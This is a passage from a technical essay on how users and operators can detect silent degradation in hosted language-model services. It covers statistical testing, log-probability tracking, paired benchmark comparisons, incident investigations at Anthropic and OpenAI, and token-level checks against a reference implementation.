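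Passing is also weak evidence that a provider serves a model faithfully. Together AI passed every test, although it had said it used quantization (possibly not on those endpoints). The paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to unofficial resellers of commercial models and found that the replies from one reseller's "GPT-5" differed statistically from those of OpenAI's. It warns that a pass does not guarantee faithful serving, because the test covers only the prompts the auditor tried.

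Both studies had a trusted reference to compare against, either published weights or the official API. Someone who buys access to Claude or GPT directly from its maker can only compare new replies with ones they saved earlier. The token-by-token check by Karvonen and colleagues is stronger, but it requires the model's weights, so it isn't available for closed models.

### Watching a single token

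Some APIs return log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. Small changes can be detected in these values long before they are visible in the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token. They averaged each candidate token's log-probability over repeated requests, measured how far the averages moved between two periods, and shuffled the results between the periods to test whether the movement was larger than chance would produce.

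This method could detect a single step of further training in tests on deliberately altered models. Running it every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. But it needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned.

The team also tracked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with public weights. It asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. So the team had good evidence that outputs had changed but could not find out whether the cause was new weights, new software or different chips. Some changes may not have mattered to anyone. On one endpoint, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities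 stayed the same, probably because of a superficial tokenizer change.

This kind of tracking works best for changes that affect every request. To avoid false alarms, the team compared averages of 24 requests and flagged a change only if the averages differed by at least 1.0. If one of those 24 requests hit a faulty server, its log-probabilities would have to be off by 24 on average to trigger a flag, a factor of about 26 billion in probability. A fault that affects 1% of requests would therefore almost certainly go unnoticed. Claude's compiler bug might also have been invisible because it left the logits unchanged, so log-probabilities calculated directly from them would have looked normal.

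Where an API returns only text, near ties can serve the same purpose. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, looked for prompts whose first token varies even at temperature zero. They call these border inputs. If two tokens' logits differ by g, the leading one has a probability of

1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

when the rest are negligible. With g = 0.1, this is only 52% at a temperature of 1, but 99.995% at 0.01. At a low temperature, then, a tiny change in the model can turn an even split into the same token every time.

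The B3IT method sends very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. It later sends five of these again, three times each. Even if nothing has changed, a prompt with two equally likely answers will get the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time, so the method needs several prompts. All five prompts would do this by chance only about once in a thousand checks.

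Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints this way for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had started going to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A change counted as lasting only if it persisted for at least four days, so a fault of 56.5 hours would not have qualified. Border inputs are also the prompts most sensitive to harmless numerical variation, so a routine kernel change could trigger the same alert as a change of model.

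### Public trackers and their error bars

Most users will not build their own monitor, but they can look at public ones. One of the best known, from MarginLab, runs Claude Code daily on software tasks from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark. According to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, Anthropic's 2025 postmortem prompted the project, and its operators are not affiliated with the model companies.

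*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the change in score that the tracker treats as statistically significant.

| Tasks | Time to collect at 50 a day | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 day | ±13.8 points |
| 350 | 1 week | ±4.8 points |
| 1,400 | 4 weeks | ±2.3 points |

The daily figure roughly matches a simple statistical estimate of the uncertainty in one score near 50%. If the baseline also came from only 50 tasks, it would be just as uncertain, and a change would have to be about 20 points to cross the threshold. Even if the service didn't change, its daily score would cross a threshold set at the 0.05 level on one or two days a month.

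In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to write less to Claude Code, which lowered one test score by 3% and was in place for four days. A tracker with these thresholds could not have confirmed a drop of that size in that time. It would probably also have missed the bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from idle sessions, because automated benchmarks don't normally leave sessions idle.

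The tracker always runs the latest release of Claude Code, so it measures what users of the product get, and a decline could come from the application, the model or the servers. Cost also limits this kind of monitoring. According to Chauvin and colleagues' paper on log-probability tracking, DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### The suspicion that providers cut quality on purpose

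Many users think the decline is deliberate. A provider could save money by secretly quantizing a model, shortening its reasoning or sending some requests to a smaller one. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in the second half of 2023, and the company denied making significant changes to its models after release. The Decoder also describes an industry-wide shortage of computing power that has led to outages and higher prices. According to Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?*, users again speculated during the 2026 complaints about Claude Code that Anthropic was trying to save money.

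Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* describes the evidence on both sides. Stella Laurenzo of AMD analysed thousands of sessions and concluded that Claude had been reasoning less deeply since the start of the year. Other users pointed to falling benchmark results. The researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the benchmark runs used different sets of tasks, and that the differences were small on the tasks they shared. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, attributed the changes mainly to product choices, including changing default settings and making Claude's thinking less visible. His colleague Thariq Shihipar denied that Anthropic weakens its models to cope with peak demand.

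Anthropic's investigation later showed that the users had been right about the decline. One of the three causes was Anthropic's deliberate decision to lower the default reasoning effort, but that change came on 4 March, so it cannot explain a decline that began in January.

Anthropic said in 2025 that it never reduces model quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". Sceptics can point out that this list omits cost. In 2026, Anthropic said more broadly, "We never intentionally degrade our models", in the same post that explained its decision to lower the default effort. The statement and the decision are compatible if "models" means the weights and the servers that run them, though that distinction matters less to a user who receives a worse answer.

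An OpenAI employee made a similar distinction in an online discussion. The employee wrote that OpenAI does not change the weights or behaviour of a model in the API with the time of day or in the months after release, and does not quantize models to handle load. The exceptions were numerical variation, bugs, slower replies under load, and model names that are meant to switch to newer versions. The employee also wrote that OpenAI may change the tools, system prompt or default thinking time in ChatGPT and Codex, and that its published notes do not list every small change.

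Log-probability tracking found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints, which gives OpenAI's claim some independent support. But it is weak evidence about time of day, because each average covered 24 hourly requests. A model that got worse every afternoon and recovered every night would have produced nearly the same average each day. A test of the time-of-day theory would have to compare busy hours with quiet ones.

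### Telling a saving from a bug

Some observations make one explanation more likely than the other.

| Observation | If the provider is saving money | If there is a bug |
|---|---|---|
| Worse replies at busy hours | Possible, with a cheaper model at peak times | Possible, since load and batch size can trigger faults |
| A small, steady shift in the log-probabilities of every reply | Expected from quantization | Possible, but a harmless software upgrade would look the same |
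| Most replies unchanged, a few badly wrong | Unlikely, unless only some requests go to a cheaper model | Typical of an intermittent fault |
| Less reasoning on the same tasks | Expected from lower effort | Possible, if a setting changed by accident |
| Foreign characters in the text, or usage limits that run out faster | Hard to explain | Seen in documented bugs |
| A return to the old pattern after a few days | Possible, if the provider ended a trial | Expected after a rollback |

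Users most often cite the pattern in the first row, but it is among the least informative. Log-probabilities or token counts would help more, because a cost-saving change applied to all users should slightly alter nearly every reply, while an intermittent fault leaves most replies unchanged.

The two explanations can also both be true. Approximate top-k and the optimization behind the 2025 output corruption were deliberate speed-ups that caused harm by accident. Users can detect the harm with outside tests, but they can learn the provider's intentions only from changelogs, internal records or employees' accounts.

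A customer with good evidence of a change usually has to send it to the provider. A useful report includes the time, the model version, the settings, the full prompt and example replies from before and after the change. Using the official feedback button also matters. Anthropic says its privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those users have not reported, and that this slowed its 2025 investigation.

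During its own investigation, OpenAI redesigned Codex's feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that processed it. The engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. The team also tested each type of hardware separately, found slightly worse performance on some older machines, and removed them. It traced replies that switched language mid-sentence to a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the model to tokens that fit a required format. Tibo estimates that the bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions, probably too few for any of the outside tests above to detect.

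## Why operators' tests miss these faults, and which tests catch them

An operator can inspect the logits, the server logs and the record of every software change, which customers cannot see. Anthropic's users began reporting problems in early August 2025, but even with this access, the company did not confirm them until September. Its tests during that time mostly measured average quality, and the faults usually affected only a small share of requests.

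### Why Anthropic's checks did not reveal the faults

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance tests on a new version. Engineers also try it by hand and release it first to a small "canary" group. None of these checks revealed the decline that users described.

Anthropic considered its excessive reliance on noisy evaluations the more fundamental problem. Benchmark scores vary from run to run even when nothing has changed, especially on long programming tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real programming problems. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Scores also depend on the computer on which the model tries out its code. In Anthropic's internal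 experiments, described in *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, scores on another programming benchmark differed by 6 points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. A two-point drop on a test like this therefore gives an engineer little reason to stop a release.

Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes, and a benchmark that grades only final answers doesn't count the ones it corrects. In the earlier hypothetical example, the compiler bug put a mistake into 39% of replies. If that mistake made a right answer wrong in only one in twenty of those replies, the score would fall by about 2 points, which is within the noise, but users would still see the stray word or the failed edit.

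Anthropic's privacy limits also kept engineers from seeing conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. Reading more conversations would have solved only part of this problem, because the compiler bug depended on batch size and server configuration, which the text does not show.

The mixture of symptoms was also confusing, because no single cause could explain Thai characters on the Claude API, poor answers to a few Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and odd replies from Haiku 3.5.

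Finally, the company had no clear way to connect complaints with particular changes. It knew that online reports were increasing, but when they spiked on 29 August, nobody immediately suspected that day's routine load-balancing change. The change did harm only because it sent more traffic down a route that was already wrong, so a search limited to changes in the model or sampling code would not have found it.

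### Monitors that look for errors

Microsoft has had similar trouble detecting faults. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined the company's incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. People rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Monitors also raised more false alarms for the generative AI services (11.0% against 3.8%). Of the severe incidents, 14.5% involved requests that returned invalid output without an error, such as the gibberish that worn-out GPUs can produce.

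A second group at Microsoft, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), reports better detection in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*. Of 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025, monitors caught about 74% before customers complained. However, the paper assigns an HTTP error code to every incident, and a fault like Claude's, in which the request succeeds but the text is worse, produces no such code. Either Microsoft had no severe fault of this kind in those three months, or its records did not capture one. The 74% figure is therefore little evidence of how well monitors catch silent faults. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* likewise concludes that tests of serving software have to check for more than crashes.

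### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic wrote in its postmortem that it had developed evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken servers. It said it would also run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and build tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. In response to the output corruption, it added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

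Running the evaluations in production matters most for faults like the misrouting. A test sent straight to a correctly configured server bypasses the faulty router, so adding more questions would not reveal the fault. Anthropic did not publish the new evaluations or say how small a fault they can detect.

The problems with Claude Code in spring 2026 arose outside the servers, and again neither evaluations nor staff use reproduced them at first. In response, Anthropic will have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code and will run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt. It will also release changes that might reduce intelligence gradually, after a period of observation. The company also asked its models to review the code that had deleted Claude's earlier reasoning. With access to the related code repositories, Opus 4.7 found the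 bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a model normally answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly, and a fault lowers this to 60% on the requests it affects. The 20-point loss is an assumption, because Anthropic has not published the real figure. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, as the misrouting did at first, the overall score falls by 20 × 0.008 = 0.16 percentage points. If it affects 16%, as in the worst hour, the score falls by 3.2 points.

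The simplest test asks the old version n questions and the new version n different ones. Each score has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the normal accuracy, and the difference between the two scores has twice that variance. To detect a drop of δ, the operator needs

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

questions for each version. The 1.96 holds false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it detects a real drop of size δ four times out of five.

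Detecting the fault that touches 0.8% of requests takes n = 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 7.84 / 0.0016², or about 980,000 questions for each version. That is about 81 times the size of MMLU-Pro, one of the larger benchmarks, which has 12,032 questions. The fault that touches 16% of requests takes about 2,450 questions, which is manageable, but the misrouting reached 16% only in its worst hour, so a nightly test could have missed the peak.

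Adding new questions to a test lowers the smallest difference it can detect more than repeating the same questions does. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), going from one to ten answers per question reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Using ten times as many questions, with one answer each, would reduce it to about 4.2.

Because the formula squares δ, detecting a fault that affects a tenth as many requests takes a hundred times as many questions. If an operator can isolate the faulty servers and send every test question to them, accuracy drops by the full 20 points and the formula gives only 63 questions, or about 80 after allowing for the larger variance at 60% accuracy.

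The operator does not know in advance which servers are faulty, but can test each type of server separately. Testing 20 types requires a stricter threshold to keep the overall false alarm rate near 5%, which raises the number of questions needed to about 150 per type. So 3,000 questions, plus a baseline, could reveal a fault that would take nearly a million to detect from the average alone. This works only when the fault varies with a factor the operator can test separately, such as hardware, software version, batch size or prompt length.

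### Asking both versions the same questions

Giving both versions the same questions removes much of the noise, because a hard question is hard for both. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on McNemar's test, published in 1947.

The test ignores every question that both versions get right or both get wrong. Of the rest, let b be the number that only the old version gets right, and c the number that only the new version gets right. Kübler and colleagues call each of these disagreements a flip. If the new version is equally good, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses:

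p-value = Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed from k = b to k = b + c

If 15 answers went from right to wrong and 5 went from wrong to right, the p-value is 0.021. The test is exact because it uses coin-toss probabilities instead of approximating them, and one-sided because it checks only for a loss of accuracy.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about videos, gives the corresponding calculation of the smallest detectable effect. Rearranged, it becomes

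n = f(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

where f is the share of questions that flip. The fewer flips there are without a fault, the fewer questions the operator needs. The table applies both formulas to the two faults above and adds the flips that the fault itself causes.

| Type of comparison | Fault touches 0.8% of requests | Fault touches 16% |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each version | 980,000 | 2,450 |
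| Same questions, 20% flip without a fault | 617,000 | 1,780 |
| Same questions, 3% flip without a fault | 97,000 | 475 |
| Same questions, 1.3% flip without a fault | 45,000 | 345 |

Kübler and colleagues measured the lowest rate, 1.3%, when they ran the same model twice on the same server setup with greedy decoding. Verma's prefix-caching experiment, described earlier, had a rate of about 3% for one model. At a temperature of 0.3, the runs by Kübler and colleagues typically had a rate of 20%, so random sampling removes most of the advantage. But greedy decoding can skip the sampling code, which may contain the fault. An operator therefore needs a large greedy test to detect small losses and a separate test with customers' settings.

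### What the paired test detected

Kübler and colleagues tested their method on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. The table shows some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the standard 16-bit version on H100 GPUs as the baseline.

| Change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy, points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (second run) | 163 | 168 | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| Older GPUs (A100) | 327 | 363 | +0.14 | 0.92 |
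| 8-bit weights and internal values | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit KV cache and attention | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | −1.73 | below 0.00000000000001 |

The 8-bit model and the 8-bit cache changed almost the same share of scores, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the cache made the model worse. An alarm based on the number of changed answers would have treated them alike. An unpaired comparison would also have given much weaker evidence that the cache did harm, with a standard error for the difference of about 0.44 points instead of 0.19 and a p-value of about 0.04.

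The smallest loss they detected was 0.29 points, for Llama 3.3 70B with an 8-bit cache (p = 0.025). They conclude that their tests can detect losses of 0.3%, but this was a single detection. With the same number of questions and flips, the test would miss a true loss of 0.29 points about a third of the time.

The 70B model with 4-bit weights scored 17.7% in vLLM, down from 57.2% for the standard version, a drop large enough to notice without a significance test. A spot check of the same weights in another program showed a much smaller drop, so the researchers suspected a bug in vLLM. The spot check separated the effect of the serving software from the effect of the 4-bit weights.

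### Combining several benchmarks

A fault may affect everything slightly or one kind of task badly, so Kübler and colleagues combine benchmarks in three ways. The pooled test adds up b and c over all of them and treats the result as one large benchmark. The max-drop test calculates

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

for each benchmark, takes the largest value, and simulates coin tosses to find out how often chance alone would produce a value that large somewhere in the set. Fisher's method first calculates a p-value for each of the T benchmarks and then computes −2 Σ ln(p), which follows a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom when nothing is wrong.

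In simulations with up to 20 benchmarks, pooling was the most sensitive method when every benchmark got slightly worse, and max-drop was the most sensitive when only one did. Fisher's method fell between them. Among serving faults, pooling suits, for example, one that drops random tokens from every kind of reply, while max-drop suits one that appears only in long prompts or in code.

The choice of test can change the conclusion. With another 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, pooling gave a p-value of 0.21, max-drop 0.014 and Fisher's method 0.013. Most of the evidence came from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where 17 answers went from right to wrong and 4 went from wrong to right. The model might have become worse at this kind of question, or the difference might be chance. Raising an alarm whenever any of the three p-values is below 0.05 can in theory produce false alarms up to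 15% of the time, though the simulated rate was lower. After a result like this, it makes sense to run more questions like those in GPQA.

The team also shortened the tests. It ran the unmodified model ten times at a temperature of 0.3 and found 5,604 questions in MMLU-Pro whose result never changed. Dropping such questions nearly halved the benchmark but kept 86% to 89% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and the 8-bit cache. This method is better suited to detecting small numerical losses than serving faults, because it discards some questions the model always gets right. Those questions help detect a bug that removes a token to which the model gave a probability of 99%. An operator looking for bugs should discard only the questions the model always gets wrong.

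When a model answers each question several times, the researchers average the scores for each question, then randomly swap the old and new averages to see how large a difference chance would produce. Counting each repeat as a new question would overstate the evidence. They tested this method on gpt-oss-20b, with 24 answers per question. Cutting the model's context limit from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens, as a wrong configuration file could do, lowered its score from 65.6% to 58.6%, and the test easily detected the drop.

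### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

These tests can show that something is wrong, but an operator facing complaints also has to work out where to look. OpenAI had this problem with Codex in autumn 2025. Complaints increased, but the company's own use of the tool and its main product metrics showed no decline. Tibo and the Codex team announced a plan in October and published their findings on the 31st.

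They started with the redesigned feedback command, which they released a day after the plan. It let users label a session as a bug, a good result or a bad one. Each report could now be traced to the hardware that served the session, so the team hoped to collect enough reports to notice if one hardware type stood out. For example, a type might handle 5% of traffic but account for 20 of 100 complaints. If complaints were unrelated to hardware, the chance of at least 20 would be less than one in a million. A few hundred reports can therefore be enough to trace a fault that a benchmark average would hide, as long as the customers on that hardware are not unusual in some other way.

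The team also reduced the number of possible explanations. Every OpenAI employee switched to the setup that customers used. Engineers removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn on a piece of code for some requests) and began removing 80 more. Sixty independent flags allow more than a billion billion combinations, so no one could have tested them all.

One group of engineers then spent a full working week proposing possible causes and either rejecting them or fixing what they found.

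| Possible cause | How the team checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in hardware | Evaluations on each type; a statistical model of which users kept coming back | Slightly worse performance on some older hardware, which OpenAI withdrew |
| Constrained sampling | Investigation of replies that switched language | A bug that affected less than 0.25% of sessions |
| Summaries of long conversations | Evaluations after different numbers of summaries | Performance fell with each one; the team improved the method and added a warning |
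| File edits | User reports | After a failed edit, the model sometimes deleted the file and created it again, which is risky if something interrupts it |
| Slow replies | Records of response times; reported sessions | Replies had become faster overall, but the model sometimes retried tasks with longer and longer time limits |
| API software | Review of over 100 code changes; comparison of the tokens sent to the model | Two extra newline characters, which did no harm |
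| Versions of the Codex program, web search, two months of prompt changes | Evaluations on the production servers | No decline |

The statistical model in the first row related hourly user retention to the language model, software version, operating system, time of day, cluster, hardware and subscription type. Its results gave some support to the hardware evaluations. Retention is a crude measure of quality, since people stop using a tool for many reasons, but it covers real work that no benchmark includes.

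### What it proves to find no large cause

OpenAI blamed a combination of smaller faults and changes in how people used Codex. The range of checks is fairly convincing evidence that no fault affected most users, because a large drop in quality in the model or the API should have appeared in at least one of the evaluations on production servers.

The result is much weaker evidence against rare faults, because a search that finds nothing rules out only the faults it could have detected. OpenAI did not publish the size of its evaluations. If one of them tested each version on 500 different questions, and normal accuracy was 80%, it would reliably detect only accuracy losses of about 7 percentage points or more.

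Even if the constrained-sampling bug had ruined every session it touched, it would have lowered the average score by at most 0.25 points, and an unpaired test would have needed about 400,000 questions per version to detect that. Users could at least recognise the change of language, but a bug of the same size that only made answers a little worse could have gone undetected throughout the investigation.

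OpenAI also changed the system while investigating it. Removing 60 flags was good engineering, but it may have removed a cause before anyone identified it. A later fall in complaints would not have shown which change helped.

A similar episode in 2026 was resolved more quickly. On 15 May, Tibo wrote that the team was investigating complaints about GPT-5.5 in Codex but had found nothing conclusive, and that its systems were healthy. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, shared the message and joked that sometimes the explanation is that he has got used to the model and wants more. According to aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, the team announced the next morning that it had fixed two issues that could explain a decline over roughly the previous 48 hours. OpenAI published no postmortem, so outsiders do not know what the issues were, but the monitors had apparently shown healthy systems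 while at least one of them was present.

### Canaries and daily tests

A canary release can catch faults that a benchmark misses, because real users' requests vary far more than those in any test set. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on testing prompt changes, recommends sending 5–10% of traffic to the new version for 24 to 48 hours and reverting if quality or user satisfaction falls.

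Whether that is enough depends on traffic. Suppose users mark 1% of normal replies and 5% of faulty ones as bad, and the fault affects 0.8% of requests. The overall complaint rate then rises from 1% to 1.032%. By the first formula above, detecting this rise takes about 1.5 million replies from each version. A service with hundreds of millions of requests a day could collect them within hours, but a small one never would. The calculation assumes replies are independent. If sticky routing gives some users only faulty replies, the operator should assign users to versions, rather than individual requests, and count users too.

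Canaries have a drawback too, because they delay improvements. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested policies for updating predictive models as their data changed. When retraining used few resources, removing the canary improved the overall result on 11 of 13 data sets. Those models needed timely updates to keep up with changing data, whereas a faster sampling routine for a language model can usually wait two days.

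The operator has to keep testing a version once it is in general use, but daily tests will raise occasional false alarms, as they do for the public trackers. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes tests that stay valid however often someone checks the results. They work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and raises the alarm if that wealth ever reaches 20. If nothing has changed, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%.

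In a paired test, for example, the tester could stake 20% of the current wealth on each flip being a loss. The wealth is multiplied by 1.2 when an answer goes from right to wrong and by 0.8 when one goes from wrong to right. If both are equally likely, the expected wealth stays at 1. If 70% of flips are losses, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 50 flips.

### A routine for releases and complaints

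The following order puts the cheapest and most controlled checks first.

1. Before testing a release, decide how large a loss would matter. Run the current version twice to measure the normal rate of flips, and use it to calculate the number of questions.
2. Compare the old and new versions on the same questions, with greedy decoding and with customers' usual settings. Repeat a smaller test for each type of hardware, at several batch sizes and with prompts up to the advertised length limit. Cloudflare's leak, for instance, affected only very long prompts.
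3. Break a test server on purpose, perhaps by discarding the top token once in every 1,000 steps, and confirm that the tests notice. If they do not, a pass means little.
4. Remove an old workaround in a separate release from the fix that replaces it. If quality then falls, the workaround was probably hiding something else.
5. Send the release to a randomly chosen canary group, and compare it with an equally large group that stays on the old version over the same hours. If the canary does worse, roll back first and look for the cause afterwards. In the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, engineers used rollbacks twice as often as code fixes.
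6. After the full release, keep sending test questions through the same public route as customers' requests, and record the results by platform, hardware, software version and server pool. Automatic checks for unexpected characters or repeated text can cover real replies without anyone reading them.
7. Attach the time, software version, hardware and batch size to every complaint, and compare each group's share of complaints with its share of traffic. Keep one dated list of all changes for each platform, including routine ones such as load balancing.
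8. When one group stands out, take it out of service or roll it back, then try to reproduce the fault on the same configuration. Comparing individual tokens with those from a trusted copy can help here. If the complaints stop but nobody can reproduce the fault, keep the case open, because the next release may bring it back.

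## Checking a server token by token against a trusted copy

A benchmark question gives an operator one result, right or wrong, for a reply that may be hundreds of tokens long. An operator who has the model's weights can check every token instead, by running the same text through a reference implementation, a trusted and usually slower copy of the model, and comparing each token the production server produced with the one the reference would have produced. This method doesn't require grading the reply, and it counts a mistake even if the model later recovers from it.

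### How many tokens reveal a rare fault

Suppose a server using greedy decoding drops the most probable token once in every 1,000 tokens, at random. The chance that n tokens contain no such mistake is 0.999ⁿ, so a 95% chance of at least one mistake requires

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994

or about 3,000 tokens. That is only six replies of 500 tokens.

Recognising the mistake takes more data, because healthy servers also sometimes disagree with a reference. A dropped token is easiest to recognise when it was far ahead of the others. Suppose half of the dropped tokens led by more than 2 logits, and a healthy server shows a disagreement that large once in 10,000 tokens. In 20,000 tokens, the healthy server would show about 2 large disagreements and the faulty one about 12. An alarm that goes off at six or more large disagreements would catch the fault 98% of the time and give a false alarm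 on a healthy server less than 2% of the time.

Those 20,000 tokens amount to 40 replies. In the earlier benchmark example, a fault at this rate lowered the score by about 2 points. Detecting that drop takes about 6,300 questions per version, or roughly 650 if both versions answer the same questions and few answers flip without a fault.

However, the tokens must come from many requests. If only 1% of servers have the fault, the operator needs about 300 requests for a 95% chance of reaching a faulty server, however long the replies are.

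### Replaying production text

One way to compare two servers is to give both the same prompt and find the first token where their answers differ. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares serving programs this way, using Hugging Face's Transformers library as the reference. As in the baseline measurements described earlier, the tokens after the first difference can't be usefully compared, because the two servers are then continuing different text.

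Using fixed text again avoids this problem, and here the fixed text is the production reply. In this method, called teacher forcing, the operator gives the reference the prompt and the complete reply, and the reference computes logits at each position from the tokens that production generated. This also takes little compute, because the reference can process the whole text as prefill, which Karvonen and colleagues put at three to five times the speed of ordinary generation.

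The operator can then compare the logits, if production recorded them, and check where production's token ranks in the reference's output. With greedy decoding, different causes should produce different patterns in the logits and ranks.

| Cause | Production's logits | Rank of production's token in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical variation | Close to the reference | First, or narrowly behind in a near tie |
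| Dropped top token | Close to the reference | Second, often by a wide margin |
| Corrupted cache or wrong kernel results | Wrong from some position on | Anywhere |
| Wrong prompt format | Different from the start | Often first, sometimes far down |

Claude's compiler bug, which left the logits unchanged, belongs in the second row. A comparison of logits alone would have missed it.

A reference that runs on the same chips and software as production shows fewer harmless differences, but it may contain the same bug. An independent reference is less likely to share the bug, though its rounding differs more from production's. Running the reference at higher precision at least keeps its own rounding from deciding near ties between tokens. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for auditing providers, defines an ideal full-precision run and measures how far a server's logits are from it.

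Trusted code can also be wrong. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) reports that in the reference PyTorch code of two released models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, later tokens could affect the results at earlier positions. This would undermine teacher forcing in particular, because the reference processes the whole reply at once, whereas production generated each token before the later ones existed. A simple check is to change the last token of a text and confirm that the logits at all earlier positions stay the same.

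The operator should save the token IDs that production used and also tokenize the original text again, because a reference that reuses production's IDs will repeat any tokenizer error. *TokTier* (2026), a paper on faster tokenization, describes such an error in a widely used tokenizer. After processing a prefix of at least 4,096 characters, the tokenizer could return different IDs for the same input. The number of tokens stayed the same and tests that started a fresh process all passed, but 39 of 40 sampled sessions were affected.

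TokTier's checker compares a sample of live requests with a frozen reference. When it sampled 5% of requests, it detected half of the faults within 13 faulty requests and 90% within 42. Sampling more requests detects faults sooner but takes more compute.

An exact replay needs further records. Verma lists the model and tokenizer revisions, the serving program and its version, the attention kernels, the precision, the state of the cache and the batch policy. To reproduce a fault that depends on the batch, the operator also needs the other requests in that batch, and storing them may conflict with privacy rules.

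### Setting the tolerance

A tolerance is the largest difference the operator accepts as harmless. The operator should set it from measurements on servers they have good reason to consider healthy, using the same batch sizes and chips as in production. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) found that processing the last tokens of a text five at a time instead of one shifted a quantized model's logits by up to about 0.1, so a tighter tolerance would have raised false alarms on a healthy server.

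In *SpecPilot*, Li, Chai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rewrite serving software to make speculative decoding faster. To catch any rewrite that gained speed by changing the model's output, they used token forcing, which replays each output through the original software and computes the final logits in fp32.

Even the unmodified server disagreed with this reference on 0.72% of tokens. Where its replies first departed from ordinary one-token-at-a-time decoding, the two tokens' log-probabilities differed by at most 0.232. At temperature 1, this difference equals the difference in logits. The team rounded 0.232 up to 0.25 and classed a disagreement as large if its gap was more than twice that, or 0.5.

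A rewrite fails if its disagreement rate is more than 0.5 percentage points above the original's, with 95% confidence. It also fails if it has significantly more large disagreements that the team cannot explain, for example by reproducing them on the original server.

To test the check, the researchers added 2 to the logit of every seventh token in the vocabulary, starting after 2,048 tokens of output. For the larger of two models, accuracy changed by −1.6 points, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to +0.3, so the benchmark could not establish that there was a fault. But disagreements between the server and the trusted copy rose to 2.0% of tokens, and 192 of the 200 large disagreements that the team audited had no benign explanation. The agents' development tests stopped at 2,048 tokens, so they would not have reached the fault.

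A single rule is not enough. The server that drops one top token in 1,000 adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the rate of disagreement, so it would pass the first rule however many tokens the operator checked. The second rule could catch it. The choice of gap matters as much as using both rules.

| Gap that raises an alarm | What happens |
|---|---|
| Any difference | At a healthy rate of 0.72%, 3,000 tokens produce about 22 alarms, and 97% of 500-token replies contain at least one |
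| More than 0.05 | A single bf16 rounding step of 0.125 can raise an alarm |
| More than 0.5 | The check misses a dropped token if it led by less, such as 62% to 38% |
| More than 5 | The check misses a dropped token with a probability of 97% if the next one had 3%, a gap of about 3.5 |

An operator who starts with the first setting will soon ignore the alarms, and switching from there to the last setting will hide much of the damage. The operator can test a tolerance between these extremes on the deliberately broken server from the release routine.

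### From a wrong token to a minimal reproducer

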